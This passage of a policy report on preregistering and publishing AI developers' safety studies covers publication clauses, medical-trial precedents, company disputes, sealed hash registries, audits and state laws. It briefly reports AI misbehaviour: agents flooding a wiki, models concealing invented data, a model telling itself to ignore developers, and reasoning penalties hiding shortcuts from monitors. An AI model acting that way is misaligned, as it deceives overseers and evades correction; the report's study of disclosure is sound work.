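
1. This commitment covers every study, including pilots, that measures whether our models cause or prevent a harm on the attached list.
2. It binds us from registration, which staff complete before the first participant starts or the first answer is scored.
3. We publish the results within 60 days of the last measurement, or on the day we release the model if that is earlier.
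4. We report the registered primary outcome for all participants, with a 95% confidence interval, and list every exclusion and every change to the plan.
5. Managers have 14 days to comment. They may correct factual errors but may not change the conclusions or stop publication.
6. We may remove only personal data, details that would help someone cause serious harm, and security flaws that nobody has fixed yet. A named outside reviewer approves each removal, and we state what kind of information is missing.
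7. If we stop a study early, we publish the reason and the results so far within 30 days.

### Testing the clause on an unwelcome result

Under this clause, the company in the invented trial could still publish its analysis of 170 people. But it would also have to report the registered result, an increase of 14 percentage points in the share of people who copied the wrong answer, with an interval from about 2 to 26. It could not wait until after the launch to do so. If it had cancelled the project after the pilot, it would have had to publish the pilot's results.

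The draft counts its 60 days from the last measurement, however, so staff could delay publication until well after the launch by continuing to recruit one person a week. Counting from an end date in the registration would fix this, as long as the model report also lists any study still under way. The company might also change the chatbot slightly and argue that the trial no longer applies to it. The clause allows that argument, but readers would have the results and could judge it.

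A company that has promised to publish its results can still avoid publishing bad news by not looking for it. Suppose managers expect a 40% chance of a bad result, which would cost the company $10 million if published, and a 60% chance of a good one, worth $2 million. If they can withhold bad results, the study is worth 0.6 × 2 = $1.2 million to them, before the cost of running it. If they have promised to publish, it is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 10 = −$2.8 million, so they won't run it.

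A good result would have to be worth more than about $6.7 million to change their minds. It may well be worth more than $2 million once readers know that the company would have published a bad one, but it may still be worth less than $6.7 million. A publication commitment therefore works best alongside a list of studies that the company must run before each release.

### Publication rights in industry-funded medical trials

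Drug companies often pay hospitals and universities to run trials, under a contract that settles who holds the data and who may publish. Typically, the company keeps the full database and each hospital keeps the records of its own patients. Researchers send a draft paper to the company, which has a month or two to comment and sometimes longer to file patents. In a trial with many hospitals, each usually has to wait for the joint paper, or for a year or more, before publishing its own results.

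A developer with the right to approve a paper can block it, while a right to comment only lets the developer delay it. A developer that alone holds the data can also block a paper by withholding the data from researchers.

*Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2006) examined the protocols of 44 company trials approved in Denmark in 1994 and 1995. Forty of the protocols restricted publication. In 22, the company owned the data, had to approve the paper, or both. None of the resulting articles mentioned the restrictions.

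*Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) found similar terms in a larger sample. Of 647 protocols from 2000 to 2003, 456 mentioned a publication agreement, and 393 of those gave the company a right to review papers or reject them. Twenty-five published articles suggested that their authors had been free to publish, but the protocols for 18 of those studies contained restrictions.

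These studies show how often companies had such rights but not how often they used them to stop a paper. The best-known case involves Betty Dong, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco. The maker of Synthroid, a thyroid drug, paid her to compare it with cheaper versions, and she found they worked equally well. Her contract barred her from publishing without the company's written consent. In 1995, after the company threatened legal action, she withdrew a paper that the journal *JAMA* had already accepted. It appeared in 1997, more than six years after the study ended.

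A veto over publication can also suppress results even if no one uses it, because researchers who expect a refusal may never write the paper. Leading medical journals responded in 2001 by saying they would not publish studies in which the sponsor alone controlled the data or could withhold publication.

Most AI developers' safety studies have no outside partner. Staff who want to publish a bad result are in a weaker position than Dong was, because their employer owns the data and pays their salary. When a developer does work with a university, the contract could give the university a full copy of the data when the study ends, and the right to publish after a deadline whether or not the company agrees. Outsiders know little about current terms. The Future of Life Institute found that some AI companies disclosed little about whether their external testers were free to publish.

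### Disputes at OpenAI, Meta and Google

Most public allegations that AI developers withhold results concern research on economics or products. These allegations are evidence about how companies treat unfavorable results, but they do not show that anyone has hidden a failed safety test.

#### OpenAI's economic research

WIRED based its December 2025 report on four people who spoke anonymously. According to an extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, they said that OpenAI's growing caution about negative findings had contributed to at least two departures. One of the two was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025 and declined to comment. Gizmodo adds that Cunningham now works at METR and that OpenAI's chief economist reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs and a specialist in damage control.

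OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). In an internal message, Jason Kwon wrote that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects but that, as the leading company in AI, it was expected to "take agency for the outcomes". Taking agency could mean fixing the problems that research uncovers, or withholding a finding until the company has a solution.

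OpenAI now also supports what it describes as independent inquiry by outside economists, including some at Harvard and the University of Chicago. It does not say in its description of the programme who decides whether their results are published. More research would not settle the dispute, because a company can publish more studies than before and still hold back those with the worst findings.

Later allegations were more specific. In *AI Politics 13*, Saunders summarizes an article in which anonymous sources said that Lehane had killed or sidelined several projects, including ones on AI's environmental impact, the gender gap in ChatGPT use and how ChatGPT steers people's career decisions. Lehane spoke on the record for the article, but only anonymous sources made this claim.

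Cunningham left, and Miles Brundage, the former head of policy research, wrote publicly when he left in 2024 that it had become hard to publish on everything he thought important. The reasons for the other decisions remain in dispute. Nobody seems to have come forward with a finished economic study that OpenAI refused to release. If managers stopped projects early, there may be no finished study to find, and only a rule on disclosing abandoned work would reveal those projects.

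#### Meta's experiment on leaving Facebook

The evidence about Meta concerns social media but includes internal documents. In November 2025 Reuters reported on court filings by US school districts suing the company. The filings described a 2020 project, code-named Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to the filings, Meta ended the work without publishing the result and told staff that negative media coverage of the company had tainted it. Meta said it stopped because the method was flawed.

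The method may well have been flawed, since participants knew they had left Facebook and might have expected to feel better. But a company can find flaws in almost any study after an unwelcome result. If Meta had registered the plan, outsiders could have checked whether its staff considered the method sound before they saw the result. They could also have asked whether Meta would have rejected the same method if people had felt worse without Facebook.

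#### Google's publication reviews

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for staff to publish. Current and former researchers described a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and a reluctance to release findings that made Google's Gemini models look worse than their rivals. Much of this concerned trade secrets, but a comparison showing that Gemini was less safe than another model would be a safety result, and a company could replace the model before a six-month embargo ended.

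An earlier dispute at Google involved a paper on a subject closer to safety. In 2020 managers asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google staff. Google said the paper left out relevant research. Gebru said the company fired her, while Google said she resigned. The paper, which came out in 2021, was a critical review of existing work, so a promise to publish the results of registered studies would not have covered it.

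### Unwelcome findings that developers published

Developers also publish unfavorable results that they were not required to reveal. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders had done worse than much simpler tools, and Anthropic published its trial showing that programmers learned less when they used AI.

In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* described a training mistake. The company had accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, which researchers read to see what a model is doing. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Shortcuts that it openly discussed fell by 61%, which on its own might have looked like an improvement.

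OpenAI disclosed a similar mistake. According to *AI News*, the company had accidentally graded its models' written reasoning during training but found no clear sign that this had made them harder to monitor. The newsletter Ninzaverse reports that the mistake affected at least seven released models in the GPT-5 series, and that METR and two other outside groups reviewed a draft of OpenAI's account. It also says that software at OpenAI now detects such cases and posts them in a company-wide channel. That makes a mistake harder to hide, because many employees can learn of it before anyone decides whether to publish.

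Like the published trials with people, these examples do not show how often developers publish unwelcome findings. A company that has published 10 such findings has withheld about one if it publishes 90% of them, but 90 if it publishes 10%. Readers would see the same 10 reports in both cases, and more examples would not help them tell which was true.

The published cases may also be the ones less damaging to the companies. The result on sparse autoencoders set back a research programme but did not threaten a product. Google used its training mistake to support its existing policy of not penalizing what models write in their reasoning. A finding that a model about to be released makes people more dependent on it would be a much harder test of a company's openness.

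An auditor with a complete list of a company's studies could estimate the share that the company publishes. If the auditor drew 30 studies at random and the company had published all of them, the 95% upper bound on the unpublished share would be about 10%, by the same reasoning as for failed attacks.

### Existing promises

No leading developer appears to have made a binding promise to publish all its safety results. The closest promises are narrower and leave much to the company's judgement. In 2023, 15 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to publish safety evaluations of significant new models as far as this was responsible. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to be open about how they managed serious risks, unless disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit.

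Companies have sometimes avoided keeping such promises by deciding which releases count as significant. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, calling the release experimental, and published the card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

#### OpenAI's misalignment framework

OpenAI made a more precise promise in September 2026, after outside researchers exposed an incident it had not disclosed. The researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known about the incident for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure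 framework within weeks*. An EU code that OpenAI had signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the incident did not clearly fit either category.

Eleven days after acknowledging this, the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with reports on six other incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe its main terms:

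| Term | What OpenAI promises |
|---|---|
| Scope | Cases in which a model misbehaves |
| Start | Any employee may flag a case, and safety and alignment staff review it. |
| Deadline | 6 business days for a case that is ready to disclose, 12 for one that needs a minor investigation, and longer for complex cases |
| Permitted delays | Security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations |
| Disagreements | An employee who is overruled can take the case to senior leaders. |

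The deadlines for simpler cases are short, and letting any employee flag a case makes it harder for one manager to hide the case. One of the six reports covers models that invented missing data and tried to conceal their mistakes during training, which OpenAI could easily have not disclosed.

However, the slowest track is mainly for complex cases that involve other organizations, and those are often the most embarrassing. The wiki incident might have been put on that track because it involved someone else's website. Senior leaders also make the final decision on whether to disclose, and Reuters' account suggests that they were part of the problem in September.

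The framework also covers only incidents, not studies, so staff may have nothing to report if they test a safeguard that does not work or search for deception and find none. To judge the incidents that are reported, readers need to know how widely staff looked. In one case, OpenAI found 27 summaries in which a model had written instructions to itself, including to ignore developers' messages. That would be alarming in a search of 100 summaries, but much less so in a search of 10 million.

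A short deadline is also little help if nobody notices the incident. The earliest of the six incidents dates from October 2025, according to Fried and Sabin, so the public learned of it about 11 months later. OpenAI says it observed the behaviour in the last six months, which suggests that staff discovered some of it late.

#### How long voluntary promises last

OpenAI adopted the framework voluntarily and can change it. The Future of Life Institute's review of July 2026 found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models approached danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts".

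Those promises were about pausing development, which would cost a company far more than publishing a bad result. But competition also discourages publication. A company that reports its failures may lose customers to a rival that has no safer a model but keeps its failures private, so developers would find it easier to keep a promise to publish if they had all made it.

AI developers have recently made some joint promises on other subjects. In September 2026 six companies signed a White House commitment focused on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). These audits are no substitute for publication, because an auditor may see results that the public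 does not.

A company that wants to be able to change its promise can still protect studies already under way. It could state in the clause that any change applies only to studies registered after the change is announced. The company could then abandon the policy for later studies, but it would still have to publish the results of any trial it had already registered, including results it had already seen.

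## Secrecy, hazardous findings and proof of compliance

Outsiders can count the safety studies that a company publishes but not the ones it started, so they can't calculate what share was published. A promise to publish is hard to enforce, even with clear terms and a short deadline, if nobody outside the company knows that a study took place.

### The missing denominator

Even if a company abandons a drug trial, people outside the company have records of it. The hospitals, ethics board and patients know about the trial, as do the pharmacists who receive shipments of the drug and the FDA staff, whose permission is needed to test an unapproved drug on patients in the US.

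A model test may leave no trace outside the company. An engineer can write 2,000 prompts in an afternoon, run the test overnight and have the scores by morning. The only records are a log file, some chat messages and a small computing charge, all on systems that the company controls.

A single study is also harder to define. If an engineer corrects a typo in a prompt and reruns the test, outsiders could count one study or two. A workable rule is that a study begins when staff score the first answer, and every rerun keeps the same study number.

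### Sealed registration

A sealed registration lets a company prove when it wrote a plan without showing the plan to anyone. It uses a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short code. With a common method called SHA-256, the code is 64 characters long. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the code or to write a second file with the same code. The procedure has five steps:

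1. Staff finish the plan, and a computer generates a long random value.
2. They join the random value to the plan and compute the hash of the two together.
3. They send the code to a public registry, which records the date. The plan and the random value stay inside the company.
4. They run the study.
5. They publish the plan and the random value. Anyone can then repeat the calculation and check that it gives the code in the registry.

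The random value prevents outsiders from guessing the plan. If a company reuses a standard plan, an outsider may know everything except the hazard, sample size and threshold. With 20 possible hazards, 50 sample sizes and 100 thresholds, there are only 100,000 possible plans, which an ordinary computer could try in seconds. A long random value makes the number of possibilities far too large to search.

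Someone outside the company has to record the date of the plan. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of the damage that AI agents can do, finalized its plan before querying any of the models held back for the final test. It marked that version with a tag in git, a common system for tracking changes to files. But people can set the dates in git themselves, so a company would also have to send the code to an outside registry at the same time. The study also had a useful rule that if it had to correct its testing software after running a held-back model, that model no longer counted and it had to start again with a fresh one.

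#### Twenty sealed plans

A matching hash shows that a plan existed on a certain date, but not that it was the only plan. Suppose a company files 20 sealed plans before measuring how often a model succeeds at a dangerous task, and the plans differ only in the threshold. Under the first plan, the model counts as safe if it succeeds in under 1% of attempts. The second plan sets the threshold at 2%, and so on up to 20%.

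Suppose the model succeeds in 12.4% of attempts. The company opens the thirteenth of its 20 sealed plans, announces that the model scored below a threshold of 13% fixed in advance, and leaves the other 19 sealed. Anyone who checks the hash will find that it matches. This trick works every time the model scores below 20%, whereas a company that runs many tests still needs some luck to get a false success.

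A registry can expose a company that files many plans and reveals only one by numbering each company's filings. Readers would see that the company had revealed number 13 of 20 and could ask about the rest. Each filing should also include the hash of the one before it, so that nobody can remove a filing or insert one later without being noticed. The company could not hide all 20 plans in a single file, because it would have to publish the whole file to match the hash. The numbering also has to cover subsidiaries and contractors, because the company could file through them.

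The company must also be required to open or account for every filing by a set date. Suppose another company has 20 filings that have reached their deadline. It has published 14 of the studies, 2 of which found a serious problem. It cancelled 3 before collecting any data, which an outside reviewer has confirmed, and has kept 3 sealed because the results are hazardous. Among the published studies, 14% found a problem. If all three sealed studies did too, the figure would be 5 of 17, or 29%. The range is wide, but readers could not have set an upper limit if the filings had not been numbered.

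*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, offers a way to penalize abandoned filings. Evaluators set a total error budget in advance, and every confirmatory audit they start uses up part of it, even if they never finish. A developer could apply this to safety claims. To rule out a 1% rate of harmful answers with 95% confidence, a single test needs 299 attempts without a harmful answer. If the developer splits the same 5% risk of error equally among 20 tests, each gets 0.25% and needs 597 such attempts. The developer then gains little by revealing only its best test, because that test had to meet the stricter standard anyway.

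A full account of a study often includes amendments and failed runs. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a registered audit of how evaluation choices affect model rankings, logged 147 amendments and a check of each one. It kept every negative result and disclosed four faulty launches that were stopped and redone. If a developer ran a large testing programme and reported no amendments or failed runs, an auditor would have good reason to look more closely.

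### Reasons to keep a study secret

Carro and colleagues let evaluators register publicly, privately, or with a secure third party or review board, depending on what the study contains. A developer may have good reasons not to register publicly, but each reason usually applies to only part of a study.

#### Trade secrets

A registration that names the exact model can reveal a product before its launch, and a description of a training method could save a competitor months of work. Such details usually take up only a few lines. In the earlier example of a method for reducing deception, the company could publish the hypothesis, sample size, primary outcome and decision rule, and seal the description of the method until the model comes out. Outsiders could not check whether the test suited the method until then, so any objections on that point would come too late to improve the study.

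An auditor could read the sealed part sooner. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers. In mergers, for example, a "clean team" reads confidential material but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. A similar team could compare a sealed plan with the final report and publish a list of differences, but readers would have to trust the team's judgement about which differences mattered.

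#### Hazardous details

If a company reported that its model helps with one stage of making a virus but not with others, an attacker would learn what to use the model for and which stages require other help. The company could give the full study to a trusted third party, such as a government institute, and publish only the conclusion. Readers would then not be able to tell whether the tasks were realistic or whether the model had scored within a point of the threshold. The company could still provide much of this evidence by publishing the number of attempts, the success rate and its confidence interval without naming the task.

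In his proposal for a registry, Scher warned that a company can also reveal a danger by withholding results. Suppose one hazard study in ten finds something serious. If the company publishes clean results in full and withholds the rest, anyone who notices a missing result will know that the study found something. The company can avoid this by leaving out the same details from every hazard study, but readers then learn less about the nine harmless studies as well.

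Some findings are dangerous only for a while. If red-teamers discover a way past a model's safeguards, the company can fix the flaw before publishing. When it registers the test, the company should set a publication deadline that it can extend only with an outside reviewer's approval. Otherwise, a flaw that is hard to fix could stay secret indefinitely.

#### Test questions that enter training data

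A good registration includes every prompt word for word, which creates a problem if the registry is public. AI companies collect training data from the internet, so the next model may learn the test. A model that has learned to refuse the 500 requests in a test will get a perfect score and may still comply with similar requests that aren't in it. Leaked answers to a test of dangerous knowledge would instead make a model look more dangerous than it is. Even a description of the scenarios might help a model recognize that it is being tested.

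A company can register the hash of the question file and publish the topics, the number of questions and a few examples that it will not use again. Outsiders could later confirm that staff had not changed the questions, but they could not judge whether most of them were any good. Once the company publishes the full set, it has to write a new one for the next model.

Brundage and colleagues suggest adding canary data, usually an unusual string in the test file. If a model can reproduce the string, its developer probably trained it on the file. A model that can't reproduce it may still have been trained on the questions, because someone could have removed the string first.

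None of this stops a developer from training on questions it wrote. Kaur proposes that independent bodies hold test sets under controlled access. Brundage and colleagues add that companies should promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's questions without permission. Both measures protect the test from the developer, but they also prevent its staff from reading the questions to find out why their model failed.

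### Who could check compliance

#### Auditors with access to run logs

The 48 authors of *Frontier AI Auditing* describe four levels of audit and give rough estimates of the cost.

| Level | Length | Estimated cost | What the auditor could learn about hidden results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Usually a few weeks | $300,000 to $600,000 | Little, because the auditor mostly takes the company's word |
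| 2 | Several months | $1 million or more | Whether the company picked favourable results in the areas examined, but not whether it hid training runs |
| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs |
| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs |

In January 2026 the authors recommended the first level for leading AI developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They thought the two highest levels were not yet feasible.

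The paper also recommends that auditors preregister their own tests, so that early findings do not influence what counts as a pass. An auditor could extend the idea by comparing a random sample of the company's run logs with its registered plans. Sampling can catch a company that repeatedly fails to register studies, but it will probably miss a single deliberate omission. Suppose staff ran 5,000 safety tests in a year and left 100 of them out of the registry. A random sample of 150 logs would include at least one of the missing tests about 95% of the time. If the company had hidden only one test, the same sample would have a 3% chance of including it.

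The auditor also needs a complete log to sample from. A tamper-evident log, with entries linked by hash like the numbered filings, would expose later deletions but not a test the engineer ran outside the logging system. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing a company's declared work with its use of computing power, which suits large training runs better than small tests. An overnight test of 2,000 prompts might use 10 million tokens, or 0.001% of the daily total at a company whose models process a trillion tokens a day.

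Employees are more likely to know about a single hidden study. The paper proposes protected channels for whistleblowers and, at the highest level, rewards for reporting computing that the company has not accounted for. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the paper proposes that auditors draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors can. It also warns against letting companies choose and pay their own auditors, which has repeatedly caused problems in other industries.

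#### Embedded researchers, governments, journals and funders

An outside researcher who works inside a company for several months could learn about things that are never logged, such as a manager's decision to cancel a study after a bad pilot. The researcher would need a contract that guarantees the right to publish, or the company could block publication, as the maker of Synthroid once did. Even then, a researcher who hopes to be invited back may hesitate to use that right.

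A government institute is better placed to store hazardous plans because it can have secure premises and security-cleared staff. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) goes further and proposes that high-risk organizations register research plans with official verification authorities. The proposal is meant to enforce limits on dangerous research, but it also shows a benefit of compulsory filing, which is that an organization that bypasses the system cannot easily claim it broke a rule by accident. The paper suggests automating the review to avoid the delays of ethics boards and drug regulators, and accepts that officials would struggle to predict what a project might lead to. If the filings stayed secret, the public would still depend on the institute to disclose that a company had not reported a result.

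Funders can hold back part of a grant until the results are public, but neither they nor journals have much influence over a company that pays for and publishes its own research.

### What the law requires

None of the main laws and codes appears to require developers to file test plans before testing, or to publish every result.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who receives results |
|---|---|---|
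| EU Code of Practice | In use by companies that signed it | The EU's AI Office, with a public summary in some cases |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The public, in summary, when a model is released, and a state office for risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | As in California, with a different state office |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | The public, in summary, and an independent auditor |

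Companies can voluntarily sign the EU code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model, including test results, but publish a summary only where this is needed to assess or reduce serious risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes a provision that requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. Each company therefore has to set at least one limit in advance, which is a step towards registering falsification conditions, although it can still choose how to interpret the scores.

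California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which SB 53 created, requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, and the results, when they release a new model. The duty covers assessments carried out under the developer's safety framework. Each developer writes its own framework, so it has a lot of influence over which tests count. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* contains the same rule.

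Both states allow companies to remove trade secrets and details that could endanger security. The company must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the full version for five years. An investigator could recover a removed passage, but neither section requires a list of the tests the company left out.

If a company uses a model only internally, the public may learn nothing about its risks. A California bill would originally have made assessments of these risks public, but a California Legislature analysis shows that lawmakers replaced this with confidential summaries for the state's Office of Emergency Services. The analysis also shows that they removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections. This matters because companies often hire outside testers, who may know about unpublished results.

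The laws also leave out many kinds of harm. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The hypothetical trial of a friendlier chatbot and Anthropic's real trial on learning to code would both fall outside this definition.

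#### How the laws could support registration

In New York, large developers must register with the state by 1 January 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a state office has opened registration and that the attorney general announced an enforcement team in November. The RAISE Act requires developers to list their names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not their studies. The office can ask for other information, so it might be able to add a count of safety tests. Developers normally have to renew the form only every two years, which would be too slow for a study registry.

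A large developer could more easily make its own promise enforceable by writing into its published safety framework that it will register every test of catastrophic risk and account for each one. California and New York both require large developers to follow their published frameworks, and New York can fine a company that does not, so breaking the promise would violate the law. The developer could still change the framework, but it would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

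Illinois could add a regular check, because it is the first state to require an independent auditor to review a developer's compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). An earlier draft of California's bill would also have required annual audits, but only from 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis.

The fines are small for companies of this size. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and Latham & Watkins (2026) give the same limits for Illinois. In the earlier example, publishing a bad result cost a company $10 million, so the company would save money by hiding the result even if it were certain to be fined.

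### Could registration discourage testing?

A company's lawyers might reasonably advise against registering a study. Suppose a developer registers a trial of whether its chatbot makes teenagers more dependent on it. If a family later sues, it could use the plan to argue that the company foresaw the harm. Any unexplained difference between the plan and the published report could also support a claim that the company misled the public. The company would avoid both risks if it never ran the trial.

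Courts can order companies to hand over internal documents whether or not anyone registered the study, which weakens this argument. Meta's unpublished research on leaving Facebook became public through a lawsuit. Registration would mainly help people learn which documents to ask for.

Registration can also protect a company. California and New York do not penalize a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. A dated plan and a complete account of the results would be good evidence of both. Nobody seems to have measured whether registration makes AI developers test less, and the effect probably depends on whether testing is optional. If a regulator required the trial before release, the company could not reduce its legal risk by staying ignorant of the results.

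Lawmakers could also create safe harbors, which limit legal liability. Brundage and colleagues propose them for auditors and outside researchers who test models in good faith, but warn that a careless version could leave nobody responsible for harm. Extending safe harbors to developers would be riskier. A 2005 US law is a partial precedent. It keeps certain reports of medical errors out of most lawsuits so that hospitals will share them with safety organizations. Patients can still obtain their ordinary medical records.

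A similar rule for AI could protect the plan but not the results. Courts would not treat a company's decision to register a trial on dependence as proof that it knew its chatbot caused dependence. If the trial then found that the chatbot did cause dependence, the family could still use that finding.
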